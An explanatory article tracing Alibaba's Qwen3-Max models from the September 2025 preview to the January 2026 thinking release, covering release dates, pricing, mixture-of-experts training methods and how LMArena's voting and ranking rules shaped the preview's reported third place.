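# From Qwen3-Max-Preview to Qwen3-Max-Thinking: how Alibaba's flagship model developed, September 2025 to January 2026

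## What are Qwen3-Max-Preview and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and when did each appear?

Qwen3-Max is a large language model from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. It has more than one trillion parameters and was the largest model the team had released when it first appeared. Alibaba released it in four steps. Qwen3-Max-Preview, which answers questions directly, came out on 5 September 2025. Qwen3-Max-Instruct, the official release of the direct-answering model, followed on 24 September. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking to work through a problem at length before answering. It released an unfinished version (the Thinking preview) on 3 November 2025 and the full model (the final version) in late January 2026.

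Alibaba's two most prominent claims for Qwen3-Max are about different models. Qwen3-Max-Preview placed third on LMArena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking got perfect scores on two mathematics contests while Alibaba was still training it.

### Some vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. It computes how probable each possible next token is given the tokens so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them.

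In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, the post that announced the official release, reports that Qwen3-Max was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. After pre-training alone, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all later training. It includes practice on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often put "Instruct" in a model's name when its post-training has taught it to follow instructions.

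A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one point in training. Developers save many of them and can release one while training continues, as Alibaba did in November 2025. Checkpoints of the same model can differ considerably in ability, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which checkpoint was tested.

A reasoning model is post-trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. Alibaba calls this "thinking", and some of its models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off.

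All four Qwen3-Max releases have closed weights, meaning that Alibaba has not published their parameters (here, the same thing as weights). Most smaller Qwen models have open weights, which Alibaba publishes so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the models. Alibaba runs Qwen3-Max on its own or its partners' machines and sells or gives away access through Qwen Chat, its chatbot site, and through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a model by name and receive answers. Because the weights are closed, outsiders can't count the parameters, and Alibaba has said only that there are more than a trillion.

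### The four releases

| Release | Opened to users | Reasoning model? | Finished? | API name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 5 September 2025 | No | No | `qwen3-max-preview` |
| Qwen3-Max-Instruct | 24 September 2025 | No | Yes | `qwen3-max`, or `qwen3-max-2025-09-23` |
| Thinking preview | 3 November 2025 | Yes | No | `qwen3-max-preview`, with thinking switched on |
| Final version | 26–27 January 2026 | Yes, with thinking optional | Yes | `qwen3-max-2026-01-23` |

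The date for Qwen3-Max-Preview comes from Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* (2025), the log for Model Studio, the company's platform for developers. VentureBeat reported at the launch that anyone could try the model that day in Qwen Chat, and that developers could use it through Alibaba's API or OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. When someone asked whether this was a non-reasoning model, Binyuan Hui, a scientist on the Qwen team, replied that reasoning features were "on the way". One early user thought the model switched to something like reasoning on hard problems, laying out its answer step by step. This account is anecdotal, and it doesn't conflict with Hui's reply, because a model can show its steps without having been trained as a reasoning model.

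Alibaba Cloud releases preview models to try out new capabilities and collect feedback, according to its *Model decommissioning policy*. It updates them more often than its stable models and can shut one down 14 days after announcing its retirement, compared with three months for a stable model. A test result for `qwen3-max-preview` therefore strictly describes only the model as it was on the day of the test.

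The official release of 24 September, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was still a non-reasoning model. Alibaba had mainly improved its performance on programming and on agent tasks, in which a model calls outside tools over several steps. It was available in Qwen Chat and through the API as `qwen3-max`. The longer name with a date in it refers to a snapshot, a fixed version that stays the same when Alibaba later points `qwen3-max` to a newer one.

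In the same post, Alibaba Cloud announced that Qwen3-Max-Thinking had scored 100% on AIME 25 and HMMT, using a code interpreter and several parallel attempts at each problem. It described the model as "still under active training" and promised a public release in the near future. On 27 October, the model list in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LLMs* (2025) still carried a note that Qwen-Max did not support deep thinking. Nobody outside the company could use any checkpoint of Qwen3-Max-Thinking until its preview opened on 3 November, forty days after the announcement. Until then, outsiders could not verify the perfect scores, and anyone who tried Qwen3-Max was using a different model.

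Alibaba released the Thinking preview under the existing API name `qwen3-max-preview`, as a thinking mode that developers turned on with `enable_thinking=True`. The name therefore covers two of the four releases, and readers who see it in a results table have to check whether thinking was on. Tongyi Lab's *The Tongyi Weekly* (2025), a newsletter from the Alibaba research institute that houses the Qwen team, described the model on 7 November as being at an "intermediate stage" and invited people to try it in Qwen Chat. Tongyi Lab also repeated the perfect scores in nearly the same words as in September. It is unclear whether anyone had rerun the contests on the checkpoint that users now had.

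The final version of Qwen3-Max-Thinking has three dates, which refer to different things. The snapshot's name contains 23 January 2026. Qwen announced the model on 26 January in an X post, reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Qwen3 Max Thinking debuts with focus on hard math, code*. Alibaba Cloud's *Model lifecycle and updates* (2026) dates the API entry 27 January. Everyone could use the model in Qwen Chat, and developers could access it through Model Studio. It combines thinking and non-thinking modes, and in thinking mode it can search the web, extract the content of web pages and run code while it works on an answer.

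The plain name `qwen3-max` also came to refer to different models on different access points. By 11 February 2026, the date of Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026), the name had moved from the September release to the final version on the company's Singapore and Beijing access points. On the Virginia access point, it still referred to the September model, which has no thinking mode. Customers there could use the Thinking preview but not its successor. Results that developers reported for `qwen3-max` that month could therefore have come from either of two models released four months apart.

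### Benchmarks that come up repeatedly

Most of the evidence about these models consists of scores on a handful of standard tests.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. AIME 25 contains the 30 problems from the two papers of February 2025.
- HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is a generally harder contest for secondary-school students. HMMT 25 means the February 2025 problems, though Alibaba also reported a score on the November 2025 round for the final version.
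- GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to defeat skilled non-specialists, even ones with a search engine.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of about 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in many academic subjects. Alibaba reports scores with and without tools separately, and the two aren't comparable.
- LiveCodeBench takes problems from recent programming contests and runs the model's code to see whether it works. Its makers keep adding new problems, so that testers can pick ones a model is unlikely to have seen in training.
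- SWE-bench Verified presents 500 real problems reported in open-source software projects, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

### Context window and price

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both the request and the answer. Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 list gives every Qwen3-Max model a window of 262,144 tokens, of which the user's input may take up 258,048. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis lists 262k tokens for the September preview in *Qwen3 Max (Preview) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* and 256k for the final version in *Qwen3 Max Thinking*. Both figures refer to the same window size, since 262,144 is 256 times 1,024. The firm estimates that the window holds more than 380 A4 pages.

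In thinking mode, Alibaba also limits reasoning to 81,920 tokens and the answer that follows to 32,768 tokens. The February list has the same limits for the Thinking preview and the final version, so at that point the newer model could not use more tokens for reasoning.

Press reports have gotten prices wrong because Alibaba charges different rates in different regions. The rates also depend on the length of the request. The table gives prices from the February 2026 list in US dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second. The preview column applies to `qwen3-max-preview` with or without thinking.

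| Input tokens in the request | International, preview and final version | Mainland China, preview | Mainland China, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K | $1.20 / $6 | $0.861 / $3.441 | $0.359 / $1.434 |
| 32K to 128K | $2.40 / $12 | $1.434 / $5.735 | $0.574 / $2.294 |
| 128K to 252K | $3 / $15 | $2.151 / $8.602 | $1.004 / $4.014 |

The preview already had these prices in both regions in October 2025. Between the preview and the final version, the international price didn't change, and the mainland China price fell by more than half. VentureBeat's launch report gave the preview's mainland China prices without labelling them as such. Comparing those with the final version's international prices, which Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) gives correctly, makes it look as if output became about 74% more expensive.

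Alibaba bills the chain of reasoning as output, so an answer can cost more even when the price per token is unchanged. At the lowest international rate, a request of 10,000 tokens with a direct answer of 2,000 tokens costs 2.4 cents. If the model first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, the same request costs about 20 cents. A chain that runs to the full 81,920 tokens adds 49 cents by itself. These costs are the practical reason to check how much computation went into each answer when a score improves.

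Alibaba has since replaced Qwen3-Max several times. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first Max model with downloadable weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba launched the latest, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that its weights are closed again.

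## How was the underlying Qwen3-Max model trained?

Qwen3-Max-Base is Alibaba's name for the network at the end of pre-training, before the post-training that produced Qwen3-Max-Instruct and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Most of the public information about it comes from a few sentences in Alibaba Cloud's September 2025 post. Besides the parameter and token counts, Alibaba disclosed that the model uses a mixture-of-experts design and follows "the design paradigm of the Qwen3 series", the smaller models that share its name. The post also refers readers to three papers by Alibaba researchers that explain the methods much more fully, but the largest model in any of them has 235 billion parameters, less than a quarter of Qwen3-Max's size.

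### How a mixture of experts works

Like nearly all large language models, Qwen3 models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through all of the feed-forward parameters. A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router.

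For each token, the router computes a score for every expert and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest probabilities, multiplies each one's output by its probability and adds the results. Each layer has its own router, so a token can go to different experts in different layers.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses all of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active for each token determines how much computation that token requires. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes mixture-of-experts models with 128 experts per layer, eight of which run for each token. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 94 layers and 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. With the same pre-training data,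 the Qwen team's mixture-of-experts models performed about as well as its dense models while using a fifth as many active parameters. Qwen3-Max presumably also runs eight of 128 experts, but Alibaba hasn't confirmed this.

### Why the router needs balancing

The router learns at the same time as the experts, so it can come to favor a few of them. If one expert happens to be slightly better early on, the router sends it more tokens, so it gets more training, improves further and attracts still more tokens. The other experts barely learn, and most of the model's parameters are wasted. An uneven load also slows the model down, because developers spread the experts over many GPUs and a layer can't finish until the GPU with the busiest expert has finished. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) had to start their networks with a roughly equal load on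 each expert, because an uneven start could exhaust a GPU's memory before their balancing method took effect.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven routing to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, a paper from the Qwen team and two universities, give the standard load-balancing loss as:

L = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

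Here N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that the router sends to an expert, and P is the average probability that it gives that expert. In the simplified case where each token goes to only one expert, the loss is 1 if the load is perfectly even (every f and P equals 1/N) and N if the router sends every token to the same expert with a probability of 1.

The formula needs P as well as f because f is a count, and a tiny adjustment to the router usually leaves it unchanged. The count alone therefore gives training no direction in which to improve. The probabilities in P change smoothly, and multiplying them by f pushes hardest against the busiest experts.

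The result depends heavily on which tokens go into the calculation. Suppose a router with two experts has specialised completely, sending every code token to expert A and every prose token to expert B, each with a probability of 1. In a batch of only code, f and P are both 1 for A and 0 for B, so the loss is 2 × (1×1 + 0×0) = 2. The loss is also 2 for a batch of only prose, with the experts swapped. If we pool two such batches of equal size before calculating the loss, each expert has half the tokens and an average probability of ½. The loss is then 2 × (½×½ + ½×½) = 1, the minimum when f and P are equal, although the routing is the same.

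| What the router does | Loss per batch | Loss over both batches |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everything to A | 2 | 2 |
| Sends code to A and prose to B | 2 | 1 |
| Splits code and prose evenly between A and B | 1 | 1 |

When the penalty is calculated separately for each batch, it is as high for full specialisation as for sending all the text to one expert. This pushes the router to split every kind of text evenly between the two experts, so both get much the same training.

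### What the global-batch loss changed

Before this work, most open-source training software scored each micro-batch separately. In large-scale training, a micro-batch is the set of texts that one group of GPUs handles. It is often only a few texts long, and developers commonly fill it with text from one domain, so the all-code batch in the example is fairly realistic. The global batch is all the micro-batches the model processes before it updates its parameters. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, it contained 512 or 1,024 texts.

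They solved this by having the groups of GPUs share their counts. Every group then calculates the loss with the shared f and its own P, and the average over all groups equals the loss for the whole global batch. The groups exchange just one number per expert, which takes little time. Developers with too few GPUs to process a global batch at once can keep a running count across successive micro-batches, which works nearly as well.

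Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it hasn't seen. With the 15-billion-parameter model, balancing over 512 texts instead of 16 reduced perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60 and raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 48.1% to 54.3%. The score on a Chinese-language exam stayed flat. Benchmark scores are noisy. In one series with the smallest model, the GSM8K result was better with 128 texts than with 512.

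A larger batch contains more tokens and more varied ones, and either could explain the improvement. To separate the two, the researchers balanced over a random sample of the global batch that was the size of a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch (8.038) and clearly better than with an ordinary micro-batch (8.167), so variety accounted for nearly all of the gain.

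The experts also specialised more with global balancing. Many had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas with micro-batch balancing none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. Global balancing has to start early because routing patterns become fixed quickly. A model that switched to it after a tenth of its training gained only about half of the possible improvement in perplexity.

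Global balancing slowed training of the 43-billion-parameter model by 5.8%, mainly because the load could now be uneven within a micro-batch. Adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6% with little loss of quality.

This is good evidence that the method works, though only at a much smaller scale than Qwen3-Max. The longest test run used 400 billion tokens, about a ninetieth of Qwen3-Max's total, and Alibaba hasn't published a comparison showing how much the loss helped its trillion-parameter model. Other researchers have since used the method as a baseline on the Qwen3 architecture, in *Function Over Form* (2026). *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* argues that balancing methods generally work from noisy samples, and proposes balancing the expected routing over all data instead.

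### The 36 trillion tokens

Alibaba hasn't described the text that Qwen3-Max was trained on. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes the text used for the smaller Qwen3 models, which were also trained on 36 trillion tokens. That text covered 119 languages and dialects and included books, code, scientific material and trillions of tokens generated by earlier Qwen models. The team also used a vision model to extract text from large numbers of PDF-like documents.

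Pre-training of these models had three stages:

1. More than 30 trillion tokens of general text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens.
2. About 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text.
3. Hundreds of billions of tokens of long text, in sequences of 32,768 tokens.

The matching total suggests that Qwen3-Max was trained on much the same data, but the two training budgets may just happen to be the same size. At least the last stage must have been different, since Alibaba says it trained Qwen3-Max with a context of one million tokens, about four times the window it offers users.

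### ChunkFlow and long texts

Long texts are difficult to train on because memory use grows with length, while nearly all training examples are short. *Efficient Long Context Fine-tuning with Chunk Flow* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 99% of them were under 4,000 tokens, and the longest had about 303,000. GPUs set up for the longest text leave most of their memory unused most of the time.

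Context parallelism, a common approach, splits each sequence across several GPUs. This makes room for long texts, but short ones don't need the extra GPUs and can run less efficiently on them. When Yuan and colleagues spread the computation over 16 GPUs instead of four, training performance on texts under 32,000 tokens fell by about 65%.

Their method, ChunkFlow, packs short texts together and cuts long ones up to make chunks of roughly equal length. It processes the chunks of a long text in order. A token's attention covers only itself and earlier tokens, so each chunk needs a limited set of stored results from the chunks before it. ChunkFlow keeps those and discards most of the other intermediate results. It recomputes the discarded results when it works backwards through the text to calculate how the parameters should change. Many chunks therefore go through the network twice, but the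 parameter changes are mathematically the same as in ordinary training.

Peak memory then depends mostly on chunk size. With a 7-billion-parameter model and chunks of 2,000 tokens, raising the maximum text length from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased peak memory only from 41.6 to 45.6 GiB.

Alibaba says ChunkFlow tripled the throughput of Qwen3-Max's long-context training compared with context parallelism. In the ChunkFlow paper, the method was up to 4.53 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used training system, when fine-tuning models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Because the models and baselines differ, this result makes a large gain plausible but doesn't confirm the threefold figure. If Qwen3-Max's training stages resembled those of the smaller models, the gain applied to only a small share of its training tokens.

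### Keeping the GPUs busy

Alibaba measured the efficiency of the whole run by model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. It reports that MFU was 30% higher than for Qwen2.5-Max-Base, its counterpart in the previous generation. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 26% or from 30% to 39%, but Alibaba did not give the MFU of either model.

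It credits PAI-FlashMoE, its own training software, which uses a form of pipeline parallelism. Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different GPUs and passes small batches from one GPU to the next. GPUs sit idle while they wait for the next batch. A mixture of experts adds further delays because every layer has to send tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and then collect the results.

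Engineers from Alibaba Cloud and a Chinese university later described a training run that may have been Qwen3-Max's. In *Tessera*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that an unreleased model called Qwen3-XL was training on 8,192 Nvidia Hopper GPUs in April 2025. It had more than a trillion parameters and used eight of 128 experts per token. The size, design and date all fit Qwen3-Max, which appeared five months later, but the paper never mentions Qwen3-Max, and Qwen3-XL could have been a separate experiment.

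Their system, Tessera, handles communication for one batch while the GPUs compute another. Throughput rose by about 13% when they introduced it during the run. A week later they switched on a component that moves flexible work into idle time, including the idle time that arises when an expert suddenly receives more tokens than usual. MFU reached 39%, compared with 32% under the older software. If this model was Qwen3-Max and Alibaba's claim is based on the 39% figure, Qwen2.5-Max-Base had an MFU of about 30%.

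Better utilisation makes training faster and cheaper, but doesn't by itself improve the model. Hu and colleagues found that the loss on another trillion-parameter model was bit-for-bit identical with and without Tessera.

### Interruptions

Large training runs can also lose time when the loss suddenly jumps and engineers have to return to an earlier checkpoint or change the data. Alibaba Cloud says this never happened with Qwen3-Max and credits the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts design. That may be right, but one smooth run doesn't show which part of the design was responsible. For example, the team also changed the attention layers in the smaller Qwen3 models specifically to make training more stable.

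Hardware failures are harder to avoid with thousands of GPUs. Alibaba says Qwen3-Max's training lost a fifth as much time to them as Qwen2.5-Max's did, and credits several tools. According to Alibaba Cloud's *SanityCheck*, one tool inspects every machine before a job starts or restarts and isolates faulty ones. Another, which the post calls EasyCheckpoint, is apparently the system described in Alibaba Cloud's *EasyCkpt*. It saves the model's state while training continues and can recover it after a failure from copies on other machines. Alibaba didn't say how many hours either run lost, so the total time saved is unknown.

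### Why outsiders can't calculate the training compute

*Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, an article on the launch, lists Qwen3-Max's specific training data and methods as undisclosed. The number of active parameters is the most important missing figure for estimating how much computation went into training the model.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Alibaba has disclosed the number of tokens, but the total parameter count is a poor guide to how many are active. According to akmaier's *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*, Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, activates 32 billion parameters. With that many active parameters, Qwen3-Max's pre-training would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Qwen3-235B-A22B activates a larger share of its parameters, about 9%. The same share of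 one trillion would be 94 billion, which would raise the estimate to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times as many. Counting all one trillion parameters as active would give more than 2 × 10²⁶, which is far too high for a mixture of experts.

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the later Qwen3.8-Max activates roughly 4% of its parameters, but Alibaba may well have changed the design by then, so the figure may not apply to Qwen3-Max.

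Another way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of GPUs by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Alibaba has published none of these for Qwen3-Max. The Qwen3-XL paper gives the number of GPUs and the utilisation, but it covers only two weeks of training and doesn't say how long the full run took. Both methods would also leave out post-training, for which the September post gives no compute figure.

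## What did Qwen3-Max-Preview's third place on LMArena mean?

In September 2025, Alibaba had its own benchmark scores and a third place on LMArena as evidence that Qwen3-Max-Preview was a strong model. The rank was less exact than it sounds, because nine models had higher scores than the preview when it ranked third on LMArena's leaderboard of 17 October.

### The launch scores

At the launch, Alibaba compared the preview with its own Qwen3-235B-A22B and three outside models: Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4 from the American company Anthropic, and V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. VentureBeat reported that the preview beat the three outside models on all five benchmarks. The news site Aigazine gives these scores:

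| Benchmark | Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many subjects) | 64.6 | Qwen3-235B-A22B 62.6, DeepSeek V3.1 59.8 |
| AIME 25 | 80.6 | 49.8 (Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek V3.1) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 57.5 | All lower |
| Arena-Hard v2 (difficult user requests, with a language model as judge) | 86.1 | Kimi K2 66.1, DeepSeek V3.1 61.5 |
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions with checkable answers) | 79.3 | Claude Opus 4 74.6, DeepSeek V3.1 71.3 |

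Aigazine lists the same AIME 25 score, 49.8, for both Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, so one of the two may be an error. Either way, Qwen3-Max-Preview's 80.6% is a high score for a non-reasoning model, equal to about 24 of the 30 problems. On SuperGPQA, it scored only two points higher than Qwen3-235B-A22B, though it has more than four times as many parameters.

Alibaba's choice of rivals favored the preview. According to Wuming AI's *Can Qwen3-Max-Preview Outperform Claude?*, Alibaba compared the preview with Claude Opus 4 without its thinking mode and included no closed reasoning models. That comparison is reasonable for a non-reasoning model, but it left out the strongest competitors. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reports that in Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3-Max generally fell short of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.

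The preview did less well in independent tests. On 8 September, Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Preview* (2025), an evaluation by a company that tests language models, placed it in the middle of the field. It missed the top five on every benchmark and the top 20 on most, and scored 17% on Finance Agent, a test of financial analysis. It did comparatively well on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. But Vals AI considered both tests too easy by then for small gains to mean much. Vals AI also found that the preview often did worse than the cheaper Qwen3-235B-A22B.

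### How LMArena turns votes into scores

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site as Chatbot Arena in 2023, and it became a company in April 2025. By that September, the site had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models (Zhang, *LMArena*, 2025). The company's main customers are the AI developers whose models it ranks, and it sells them private evaluations.

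A visitor to LMArena types any request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for one answer, call it a tie or reject both, and can keep chatting before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes about 243,000 of these conversations. They averaged 1.3 turns, with 95 tokens per request and 269 per answer, and 77% were in English.

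A plain win rate would be misleading, because a model can win often just by meeting weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If a and b are the strengths of models A and B, the probability that a user prefers A's answer is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

LMArena's software calculates the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Under this formula, the odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If users prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 2, and B to C at odds of 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C at odds of 3 to 1, which is 75% of votes. LMArena can therefore compare two models even if users have never voted on them head to head. The method assumes that preferences are consistent, so it can't represent three models that each beat one of the others, as in rock–paper–scissors.

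LMArena then converts the strengths to the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Only the difference between two scores matters, and small differences mean very little:

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50.4% |
| 17 | 52.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
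| 400 | 90.9% |

Users may also vote for an answer because it is long or nicely formatted. LMArena corrects for this with style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The method adds the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry calculation, as if each were another competitor with its own strength. The length difference is relative to the answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

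Length had by far the largest effect. When Li and colleagues first applied the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading ones. LMArena had made style control the default for text by the time it listed the preview, so the percentages above apply to answers of similar length and formatting. The correction is imperfect because, as Li and colleagues point out, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

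### How a model could be tenth by score and third by rank

Every LMArena score comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true score about 95% of the time if one could repeat the voting. More votes make the interval narrower. Until late 2025, LMArena calculated a model's rank as:

rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

Three invented models show what this rule can do:

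| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1450 | 1447–1453 | 1 |
| B | 1442 | 1439–1445 | 2 |
| C | 1440 | 1432–1448 | 1 |

C has the lowest score but shares first place with A because its wide interval overlaps A's. B scores higher than C but ranks below it only because B's score is more precise.

The stored copy of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from 17 October 2025 has these ten models at the top of the text leaderboard:

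| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `gemini-2.5-pro` | 1451 | 54,137 |
| 1 | `claude-opus-4-1-20250805-thinking-16k` | 1446 | 21,340 |
| 1 | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-thinking-32k` | 1445 | 6,312 |
| 1 | `gpt-4.5-preview-2025-02-27` | 1441 | 14,644 |
| 2 | `chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326` | 1440 | 40,052 |
| 2 | `o3-2025-04-16` | 1439 | 51,331 |
| 2 | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 1438 | 6,174 |
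| 2 | `gpt-5-high` | 1437 | 23,629 |
| 2 | `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | 1437 | 33,354 |
| 3 | `qwen3-max-preview` | 1434 | 18,121 |

Rank 3 therefore meant that two models were clearly ahead of the preview. Seven others also scored higher, but their intervals overlapped with the preview's. In one of LMArena's categories for particular kinds of request, 17 models shared first place.

The scores at the top were also close. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the preview by 17 points, which implies that users would prefer Gemini's answer about 52% of the time. A user would need many conversations with both models to notice any difference.

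Gemini's lead had been slightly larger in September. *Qwen Goes to the Max* (McGuinness, 2025) gave scores of about 1430 for Qwen3-Max-Instruct and 1454 for Gemini. With that 24-point gap, Gemini would be expected to win 53% of votes between the two. The 1430 must have been the preview's score, since LMArena didn't list the official release until 30 September.

LMArena later dropped the rule, acknowledging that it gave high ranks to models with uncertain scores, such as new ones. It now ranks models by score alone and adds a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. Under the new method, the preview would have ranked tenth in October with a spread starting at 3, so "third place" was the best position the intervals allowed. Alibaba reported the rank as LMArena displayed it at the time, and the same rule applied to every other model.

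### "Surpassing GPT-5-Chat"

In its September post, Alibaba Cloud also said the preview was "surpassing GPT-5-Chat". This was true on the leaderboard, but GPT-5-Chat was only one of several GPT-5 entries. In October, `gpt-5-chat` ranked 10th, while `gpt-5-high`, which is GPT-5 with reasoning set to high, ranked 2nd, three points ahead of the preview. That difference is far too small to show that either model was better.

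Sources also differ on what GPT-5-Chat was. The technology news site The Decoder described it as GPT-5 with low reasoning, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists it with two smaller models that ran at the highest reasoning setting.

The preview's near-tie with `gpt-5-high` (GPT-5 with high reasoning) is weak evidence about how the two would compare on difficult mathematics or programming. Many requests that people type into a chat site don't need long reasoning, so the votes may rarely reflect even a large advantage on hard problems. ChatGPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from March 2025, scored 1440, three points more than `gpt-5-high`.

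Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also uses side-by-side votes, the Bradley–Terry model and corrections for style. GPT-5-Chat ranked much higher there than on LMArena, and was in first place on 20 September, four days before Alibaba's post. The two sites had different users and paired models differently, which was evidently enough to move a model by several places.

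### The official release ranked lower

Alibaba Cloud said Qwen3-Max-Instruct was better than the preview at programming and agent tasks. As evidence, it reported a score of 69.6 on SWE-bench Verified, or about 348 of the 500 problems, and 74.8 on Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer-service tasks that require tools. The Tau2-Bench score was higher than those of Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. These are good results for a non-reasoning model, but they don't show an improvement without the preview's scores on the same tests.

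LMArena's users did not prefer the new version. On 17 October, after only 17 days on the leaderboard, it ranked 10th, level with `gpt-5-chat` and one place above a group of twelve models that included the much smaller Qwen3-235B-A22B. A new model usually has fewer votes and therefore a wider confidence interval. Under the old rule, a wider interval would have improved the new version's rank, so its low rank probably reflects a lower score.

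The fall from 3 to 10 still sounds worse than it was. Rank 10 means that nine models were clearly ahead of Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Eleven models had a better rank, so two of them were statistically tied with it, and the preview could have been one of those two. Qwen3-Max-Instruct ranked higher than the preview in two of LMArena's seven narrower categories, lower in three and the same in two.

A later table covers coding requests alone. The Chinese site AITNT republished these LMArena results on 9 January 2026:

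| Model | Coding score | 95% interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 1457 | 1448.6–1465.6 | 5,400 |
| Qwen3-Max-Instruct | 1441 | 1427.8–1453.7 | 2,000 |

The preview was ahead by 16 points, which again implies about 52% of votes. The intervals overlap, so LMArena's old rule would not have counted the preview as clearly better. Models with overlapping intervals can still differ, because it is unlikely that one score is far too high while the other is far too low. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 32 points, which just excludes zero. The table is therefore modest evidence that users slightly preferred the preview's coding answers. It deserves some caution because it is a copy, and especially because the rank ranges printed beside the scores don't fit the intervals.

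These results don't contradict Alibaba's. On LMArena, a user typically asks for code, compares two answers and picks one, often without running either. On SWE-bench Verified, automatic tests check whether the code works. Alibaba may have made the model better at long tasks with tools while leaving its ordinary chat answers the same or slightly less appealing.

The preview's January score may also combine votes on more than one version, since only the official release was a fixed snapshot. The LMArena results can show which answers users tended to like, but not which checkpoint was more capable overall.

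### The dispute over private testing

The main criticism of LMArena appeared in April 2025, five months before the preview. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site. The paper found that LMArena let some developers test many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, then release the version with the best score and keep the other scores private. It identified 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google, tested between January and March 2025.

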